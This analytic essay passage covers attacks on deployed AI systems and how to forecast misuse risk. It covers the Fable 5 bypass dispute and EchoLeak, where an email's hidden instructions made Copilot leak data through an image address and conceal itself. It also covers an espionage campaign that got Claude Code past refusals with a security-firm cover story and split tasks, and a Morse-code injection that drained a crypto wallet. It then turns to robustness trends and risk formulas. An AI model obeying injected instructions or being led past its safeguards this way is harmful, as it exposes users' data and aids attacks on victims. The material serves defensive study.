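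A success rate doesn't measure how bad each success is. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and on topic, but not that they were correct. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, modeled on one that security teams use for software flaws. The scale accounts for how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). A jailbreak that rarely works on a very capable model could then rank above one that always works on a weak model.

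## The record of attacks on deployed systems

Step 3 of the argument concerns uninvited attackers who search for failures in systems that people are already using, unlike contestants, who attack AI models by invitation and for prizes. Some uninvited attackers are on record, but one of the biggest disputes of 2026 over a model's robustness began with researchers who meant no harm.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

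Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screened requests and sent those flagged as dangerous to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

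At launch, Anthropic said it expected determined attempts to get around these safeguards, because some attackers could make money from cyberattacks. In a bug bounty, a program that rewards people for reporting flaws, outsiders had already spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, though AISI had made progress toward one in a short test.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reported this to administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national, anywhere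 in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

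Officials described something much worse, saying the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal and said the government had demanded the withdrawal within 90 minutes without giving details.

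In July, Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said no such review was required.

Anthropic has the better case on the narrow question of what Amazon's prompts achieved. It named the weaker models that could do the same work, so others can check the claim, while the officials quoted gave no example of anything those models couldn't do. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's findings, wrote "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). But Anthropic showed her the findings, and it was also testing its own product.

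### What the two sides disagreed about

An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. So officials could tolerate a bypass on GPT-5.5 that they would not accept on Fable 5. This follows step 1 of the argument, that harm depends on what a system can do as well as on how it fails.

Anthropic accepted that reasoning but measured capability by what a bypass adds beyond freely available models. Suppose Mythos 5 can do 90 of 100 hacking tasks and a freely available model can do 40 of those 90. A bypass that gets Fable 5 to do only those 40 gives an attacker nothing new, while one that unlocks all 90 adds 50 tasks. Anthropic was saying that Amazon's bypass added nothing to what free models could do. The officials feared that it did, or soon would.

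Neither side needed to know whether Fable 5 understood the code, because it would have found the same vulnerabilities even if everyone had agreed that it did not. Real understanding wouldn't have let it help only defenders either, if Moussouris is right that Amazon's researchers asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. A human expert who saw only those questions couldn't have told whether an attacker or a defender was asking.

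On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved group. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick, announcing the change, referred to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

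Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers later praised. In July, FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak.

No one has confirmed that the bypass harmed anybody. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using it, but could not establish what evidence there was (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

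The withdrawal itself was disruptive. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and a British member of parliament said that hospitals and researchers in the UK had been relying on it. The case shows that a weakness in a capable model can disrupt people's work before any criminal uses it. It is only thin evidence that criminals search for such weaknesses, because the only people known to have found this one reported it.

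### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Copilot could read a user's email and any files the user could open, and an outsider could steal some of that material by sending the user a single email. The user did not have to click on anything. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it and include confidential data in the address of an image. The user's program then fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

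Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the attack had to get past a detector for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links and a rule that blocked images from unapproved sites. Aim's researchers took about three months to find a way past these defenses, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

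Layers of this kind stop casual attackers much better than patient ones. In a hypothetical system where each of three layers independently stops 90% of attempts, a random attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. But a patient attacker who can see which layer stopped an attempt can work on them one at a time, which takes an average of ten tries per layer, or 30 in total.

Researchers carried out the EchoLeak attack, and Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected. It is therefore a little misleading for Reddy and Gujral to call EchoLeak the first known case of attackers "weaponizing" a prompt injection to take data from a product in use. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, includes an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA made three days after the flaw became public. It lists exploitation as "none" and technical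 impact as "total".

Reddy and Gujral recommend that developers separate outside text from trusted text, filter inputs and outputs, and limit what the assistant can reach. They also write that language models do not "understand" the material they retrieve, but their recommendations would make just as much sense if the models did. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss compared the assistant to a person who "does everything he reads". Even if such a person understood every word, a company would be unwise to let strangers send him instructions.

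### Attackers with something to gain

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few.

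Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted through the data it took. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers told it they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. This let them launch the campaign before its sustained activity exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and warning victims.

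Claude arguably did not understand what it was involved in, but a human contractor who heard the same cover story and saw one small task at a time might not have either. The remedy in both cases would be to look at the whole pattern of work. Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers and building earlier detection for automated attacks.

Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims, which helped the victims a little. A more reliable model with the same safeguards would have been more useful to the attackers. Improving a model's ordinary reliability can therefore increase the danger from misuse if its safeguards don't improve too.

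This is the best evidence here for step 3, because a well-funded group with a clear motive found a way around a leading model's safeguards and persisted. However, the only source is the model's developer, which says it can see only what happens on Claude.

Thieves have also used prompt injection for profit. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records an attack in May 2026 on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an agent that could move cryptocurrency. A message in Morse code led them to transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The attack relied on Grok's ability to read Morse code, and a chatbot without that ability would presumably have been safe from this message. The loss also depended on the wallet's permissions, which allowed the agent to make payments.

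### Is safety a property of the model?

The known harm from attacks on deployed AI systems is small compared with the systems' known weaknesses. Contestants have made AI agents break their rules tens of thousands of times, and AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Yet EchoLeak has no known victims, and the Fable 5 bypass has no confirmed victims. A skeptic can reasonably ask whether worst-case reliability matters as much as security researchers think.

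The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones, because the difference depends on context. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or a swindler, and the harmful part may be a link that isn't in the model's input. They therefore want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model. Email providers, for example, can block the link regardless of who wrote the message.

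Much of the record supports them. Each task in the espionage campaign looked legitimate on its own, and Amazon's prompts resembled a defender's. Mythos 5 also came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic saying that the first users would be cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government evidently judged the less protected version safer to release when it knew who would use it.

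Permissions can matter more than robustness. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a company's payment agent, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2,000. The company loses $100,000. If it caps each payment at $50, the loss falls to $2,500 with no change to the model. To get the same result by only making the model more robust, the developer would have to cut the attackers' success rate from 5% to 0.125%.

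This is consistent with the argument about capability and robustness, which assumes a fixed setting for the same reason. It also means that testers should measure the whole deployed system, including its filters and permissions, because a bare model's attack success rate may be a poor guide to the losses a careful company will suffer.

The slogan is harder to accept if it means the model's robustness is unimportant. An agent needs some permissions to be useful. Reddy and Gujral concede that keeping outside email away from Copilot makes it less helpful, and a company that wants its agent to answer customers cannot block outside messages. The developer is also well placed to stop some attacks. About 30 organizations had to defend themselves separately against the espionage group, but Anthropic could ban the accounts attacking all of them.

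Small losses may also reflect limited use, since agents without access to much money can't lose much. In June 2025 Gruss said that every Fortune 500 company he knew was "terrified" of putting agents into production, and that most organizations were only experimenting. If companies expand their use of agents faster than the agents become robust, the early record will be a poor guide to later losses.

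Attackers may not need the best models, either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a broader account of misuse, covering operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, these operations involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case with a Fable or Mythos-class model was distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another. Strong safeguards could explain why there was only one such case, but so could timing, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of that period.

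### How often do attacks happen?

Nobody seems to have a good figure for how often people misuse deployed AI systems. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. These 832 accounts far outnumber the few cases that make the news, and they are strong evidence that misuse also happens outside the laboratory. But they include only the banned accounts with enough detail to study, and calculating a rate would also require the total number of accounts or attempts.

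The count also leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, and we can't work out how many that was from the bans alone. Banning 832 attackers could mean the company caught half of a group of 1,664, or one in 20 of a group of 16,640.

The number of blocked requests also can't show how common attacks are. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and it had deliberately set them to catch many harmless requests. Suppose they trigger in exactly 5% of sessions and one session in 10,000 is an attack. Even if the classifiers catch every attack, only one flagged session in 500 is malicious, so counting every flag as an attack would overstate the number of attacks by a factor of 500.

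Reports of individual cases have a different bias, because somebody has to notice an attack and then decide to publish it. Aim's researchers waited about five months to describe EchoLeak, until Microsoft had fixed it. Companies that discover an embarrassing theft have reasons to disclose less. The best attacks may never be noticed. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the theft would have looked to the victim like a broken image.

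Unnoticed attacks are missing from the record, which makes it look too reassuring. Security firms and AI companies also publish their most dramatic cases, which makes a typical attack seem cleverer than it probably is. The record is enough to establish that determined attackers exist and that some succeed, but not to estimate what share of deployed systems they reach or how often a system withstands them.

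Developers could estimate the rate directly by having people read a random sample of all sessions. Anthropic already keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days for safety purposes. If readers checked 3,000 random sessions and found no attacks, they could be 95% confident that attacks made up less than about one session in 1,000. That could still mean nearly 10,000 attacks in ten million sessions. Readers could also miss attacks, because the tasks that the espionage group gave Claude looked like ordinary security work.

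## Forecasts and risk estimates with capability and robustness as separate trends

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate the harm attackers will do with it. The record of past incidents is too patchy to base that estimate on, so the developer has to forecast. Forecasters have had plenty of practice predicting capability but very little predicting robustness.

### A contest with one robustness question

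In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a forecasting contest with cash prizes. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt reviewed the first year's results in 2022.

| Benchmark | Task | Predicted for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
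| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | Classifying pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny color pictures of ten kinds of things, such as frogs and trucks. A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly after an attack slightly changes their pixels. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the only one of the four scores that fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly and safety properties slowly.

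The evidence for that was weak. The forecasters overestimated robustness by only 3.8 points, and the result was within their 90% range, whereas the MATH and MMLU results were outside the ranges forecast for them. If one of the four benchmarks fell short for reasons unrelated to safety, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the robustness benchmark.

Robustness kept improving slowly from a record of about 71% in 2023. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record to 73.71% by training a larger network on 300 million artificial pictures. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised it to 75.28% by modifying finished networks to ignore small variations in their internal signals. But *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues'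 network first on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard. So the best score at the contest's last target date, June 2025, was apparently between 73.7% and 75.3%.

That is a gain of 7 to 9 points in three years. Scores on MATH rose 43 points in the first year of the contest. The comparison is a little unfair, because MATH scores started at 6.9% and had much more room to rise.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may also have a ceiling well below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because some attacks had changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Models shouldn't be expected to give the original label in those cases.

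Reaching even that human level by scale alone would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips available in 2024. The record-setting network took a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as many. Forecasters can estimate the curve that robustness follows on this benchmark, but they could not have worked it out from the MATH scores.

Image models trained for robustness are also still less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared the ten most robust models in each of its categories with typical models not trained for robustness, and found the robust ones 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate. The difference has shrunk over the years, but in the most recent year it was still more than 6 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 13 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A forecaster who combines the best accuracy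 on unaltered pictures from one leaderboard with the best robust accuracy from another may therefore be describing a model that nobody has built.

One benchmark of small images can't show how robustness is changing across AI. Its attacks make limited changes to an image, while someone attacking a chatbot can write anything. Its slow progress may also partly reflect a lack of commercial interest, since a company can sell a model that is better at mathematics much more easily than one that recognizes altered images. FAR.AI's 2023 essay is some evidence against this explanation, since it describes robustness as a field with plenty of academic attention and only modest progress. But academic attention might produce quite a different trend from a large company's training budget.

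### Capability forecasts have mostly been too low

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

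Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Both forecasts were higher than most people's. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

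At least one capability forecast was too high. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that the quantitative measures in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Todd estimates that the more recent pace is 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems (88% against 80.9%). Their median forecast was much too low for Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions (62% against the best model's 82%).

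The survey covered five capability benchmarks, four categories of risk, company revenue and public concern, but included no question about how hard the models would be to attack. So while forecasters can now learn from many capability predictions, Steinhardt's CIFAR-10 question is still one of the few tests of how well they predict robustness.

Errors in capability and robustness forecasts can compound. If models turn out twice as useful to an attacker as expected, and attacks succeed twice as often as expected, a risk estimate that multiplies the two will be too low by a factor of four. In the contest's first year, forecasters underestimated capability and overestimated robustness, although one year is not enough to show that they usually make both errors together.

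Todd learned that, on the scale that matters for benchmark trends, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. For robustness, likewise, cutting an attack success rate from 1% to 0.1% is as large an improvement as cutting it from 10% to 1%, though a graph in percentage points would make it look ten times smaller.

### FAR.AI's odds

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023) gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that they never will. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. These estimates imply that if transformative AI arrives first, researchers still have a 56% chance of solving the problem later (45 divided by 80).

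FAR.AI would count robustness as "solved" if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, which it meant as a low bar. An attacker could still trick a system into giving away 10% more than it should in every trade. Attackers could also take over most of a system's resources for a time, as long as the damage was not permanent and they eventually ran out of exploits. A developer could get closer to this standard by limiting what a successful attack can do, without making the model harder to fool.

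FAR.AI thought robustness might come first either through a sudden insight or by improving gradually along with capability. It took the second possibility seriously because training on more data does make image models harder to fool. But it thought anyone who expected transformative AI within a decade should be pessimistic, given how little researchers had achieved in the previous decade.

The 20% is a forecast of whether robustness will be solved in time, so it depends on how fast capability improves as well as on robustness research. Suppose researchers have a 2% chance of solving robustness each year. Their chance of success is 20% over 11 years but 8% over four. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress since 2023, which is a reason to lower the 20% even if robustness research has gone as FAR.AI expected.

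Robustness research has also had some successes, which are a reason to raise the robustness forecast. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red greatly reduced its models' failures on the company's own tests, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two leading models in July 2026. But those tests fall far short of FAR.AI's definition, because an attacker who adapts to the defense might still cause a catastrophe. KataGo's defenses, built after the essay appeared, all failed against such attackers.

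Some of these reasons favor a higher figure and others a lower one, and we can't tell from them whether the right figure today is above or below 20%. FAR.AI called its probabilities subjective, and they are most useful for setting out the problem. A forecaster who wants to improve on them has to estimate two dates and say how the estimates depend on each other. The dependence might be quite strong, since AI systems that do good research could also work on robustness.

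### Hacking skill and jailbreak time

AISI has measured both a capability and a safeguard in terms of human expert time. It estimates how long an expert would take to do the hacking tasks that a model can complete alone, and it records how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking tasks that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
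| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute calculated in February 2026 that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The faster rate multiplies the length by 5.9 in a year, rather than 2.8. Two models tested afterward, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted.

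The new estimate is fairly stable. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model from before Mythos Preview is left out, and METR's separate measurements on software tasks imply 4.2 months. The institute limited every model to a fairly small amount of text per task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the models can do.

The measure is now running out of hard tasks. The longest one takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the institute can't tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model started failing. For most of the longest tasks, the times are experts' guesses rather than measurements. The institute says its fitted curve is an imperfect model and not a prediction.

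The jailbreak times come from only two systems, too few to support a credible forecast. A publicly known weakness still worked on the first, while the second required a new attack. Extending a line through these two points would give a falsely reassuring result. Jailbreak time would double about every five weeks, much faster than hacking skill, and after another year an expert would need over 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

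The two systems may also differ in ways unrelated to time. Safeguards depend heavily on the developer, and AISI found that some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. It also tested biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and found the same models much easier to jailbreak for other purposes. Hacking skill would ideally be compared with the time needed to jailbreak a model for hacking.

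Later results don't supply a third data point. The institute's 2026 update covers only hacking skill. The 1,000 hours that outsiders spent on Claude Fable 5 before its release aren't comparable to the seven hours, because that total combines the work of many people with different skills, and their search failed. In a proper series, the same team would attack each new generation under the same rule for when to stop. The series would also include the weaker developers' models that attackers may prefer.

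### Reliability as a third trend

Ordinary reliability also needs its own forecast. Rabanser and colleagues found in 2026 that agents' accuracy had improved much faster than their reliability, especially on general-assistant tasks. For hacking tasks, however, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of tasks models complete half the time and the length of tasks they complete 80% of the time were both doubling every eight months.

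If that is right, reliability lags behind capability by a roughly constant number of months. Suppose that today's best model completes 80-minute tasks half the time and 20-minute tasks 80% of the time. Models will complete 80-minute tasks 80% of the time in 16 months if these task lengths double every eight months, or in a little over nine months if they double every 4.7 months.

Both findings can be true because the institute's 80% is an average success rate, which doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score measures that.

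An attacker needs less reliability than a customer. The institute tests models on simulated networks that require a long series of steps, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the harder simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who could try five times would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The simulated networks had no defenders, who on a real network might notice the first failure. Still, forecasters who wait for models to become dependable before worrying about misuse will probably start too late.

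That result also came from an updated version of a model the institute had already tested, so an assessment can go out of date even if the developer never announces a new model.

### A worked risk estimate

A simple estimate of harm from misuse multiplies three numbers:

expected harmful incidents per year = N × p × h

Here N is the number of serious attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and h is the chance that the model's help then leads to serious harm. Robustness determines p, and capability affects h because a better model gives more useful help. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

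| Model | N | p | h | Expected incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Same capability, better safeguards | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Greater capability, better safeguards | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

An expected 0.1 incidents a year means about one incident every ten years. The better safeguards reduce this to one every hundred years, and the greater capability brings it back to one every ten. The developer of the last model could truthfully advertise safeguards ten times as strong as before, even though the public would be no safer.

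Understanding is not one of the three factors, which fits the idea that it adds nothing to the estimate once capability and robustness are known. Someone who thinks understanding changes the total would have to say which factor it changes, and we could then measure that factor.

The formula also shows how fast robustness has to improve. Suppose h rises in proportion to the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, growing 5.9-fold each year. To keep the risk steady, p must fall from 10% to 1.7% after one year and to 0.3% after two. If the number of attempts also doubles every year, p must fall by a factor of almost 12 each year. The assumption about h can't hold for long, since h can't exceed 100%, and a longer task is not necessarily more harmful. Even so, a developer that halves p each year could easily be falling behind.

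#### What counts as an attempt

A red team usually reports the chance that one prompt works, but N is the number of serious attempts, and a serious attacker will send many prompts. Suppose each attacker sends 100 independent prompts. If one prompt in 100 works, the attacker gets through 63% of the time. If the developer reduces that to one in 1,000, the attacker gets through 9.5% of the time, so a tenfold improvement in robustness per prompt reduces the attacker's success rate less than sevenfold.

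The same tenfold improvement makes even less difference against a more patient attacker who sends 1,000 prompts, lowering the chance of success only from almost 100% to 63%. A forecaster who puts a one-prompt success rate into the formula will therefore underestimate p and overestimate how much it falls when safeguards improve.

#### Skilled attackers

Multiplying averages can also give a wrong estimate, because the people best at getting past safeguards may also be the most able to use the help to cause harm. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attempts come from novices, who get past the safeguards 1% of the time and cause harm in 0.01% of those cases. The other 100 come from experts, who get past the safeguards half the time and cause harm in 1% of those cases.

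If we calculate the two groups separately, the novices cause about 0.001 expected incidents and the experts cause 0.5. If we first average p and h over everyone, we get 5.9% and 0.11%, and the formula gives only 0.06 incidents, which leaves out almost 90% of the risk. Novices make nine-tenths of the attempts, but better data on them would barely improve this estimate.

#### Uncertainty

Nobody has good figures for N or h, and a test can only put rough limits on p. If each of the three could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 50. With an estimate of 0.1 incidents a year, the true rate could then be anywhere from one incident in 500 years to five a year.

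Comparisons between models are more reliable. If the same people will attack an old model and its replacement, N is the same for both and cancels out. The developer then needs to know only how much p and h have changed, and testers can measure that much better than they can count would-be attackers. The comparison is less reliable if the new model's fame attracts new attackers.

### From estimates to safety cases

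Developers can make this kind of reasoning explicit in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes one for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer first has a red team measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses the result in a mathematical model to estimate how many people this effort would discourage and how much risk remains.

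Effort is a better input for a risk estimate than a success rate, because it allows for attackers who give up. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and half of those still trying give up each hour. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find, about 890 will succeed. If it takes seven hours, about eight will. With these invented figures, the improvement AISI measured would stop more than 99% of the people who would otherwise have succeeded.

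The result depends heavily on who the attackers are. If 20 of the 1,000 are professionals who would work for months, about 28 people will still succeed after seven hours, including all 20 professionals, who are probably also the most able to do harm. The developer therefore needs evidence about how persistent attackers are, which it can't get from a red team.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has to find their own jailbreak. If the first person to succeed posts it online, everyone else can copy it until the developer blocks it. A safety case that was sound at release could therefore fail the next day without any change to the model. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep updating its risk estimate after release, so that it can respond quickly when the safeguards become easier to get past.

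A reader who rejects the conclusion of such a case can say which part is wrong. A critic may dispute the claim about robustness, thinking the red team was too weak, or the claim about capability, thinking the developer underestimated how much a novice could do with the model's help. New tests could address either objection.

### Company thresholds

Several AI companies have frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. OpenAI's 2023 version rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, a model counted as "high" if it could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or give people with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough help to create a known one.

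At the start of 2025, the median forecaster in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating in this area from medium to high that year, which it did. Many forecasters had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI's reviewer thinks they were right. But they underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

A threshold of this kind is a practical version of the claim that risk depends on both capability and robustness. Its weakness is that it divides a continuous scale into a few steps. The risk formula can be rearranged to show how strong the safeguards need to be at each point. If society will accept R expected incidents a year, then

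largest acceptable p = R / (N × h)

With R = 0.1 and 1,000 attempts, p can be at most 10% when h is 0.1%, 1% when h is 1%, and 0.1% when h is 10%. If a company's "high" category covers this whole range and requires the same safeguards throughout, the requirement will be a hundred times too strict at the bottom or a hundred times too lax at the top. Anthropic widened the safety margin for Claude Opus 5.5 because of the model's capabilities, which was a sensible adjustment.

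The formula also covers only one developer's model. Because attackers can switch to a competitor's, a company may meet its own standard while the number of incidents stays the same. A government would have to do the calculation for all the models that attackers can use.

Companies also have to start work on safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose that new safeguards take a year to build and that h grows 5.9 times in that year. If a p of 5% is safe for today's model, next year's model needs a p below 0.85%. Safeguards designed for today's model would therefore be almost six times too weak by the time they were finished.
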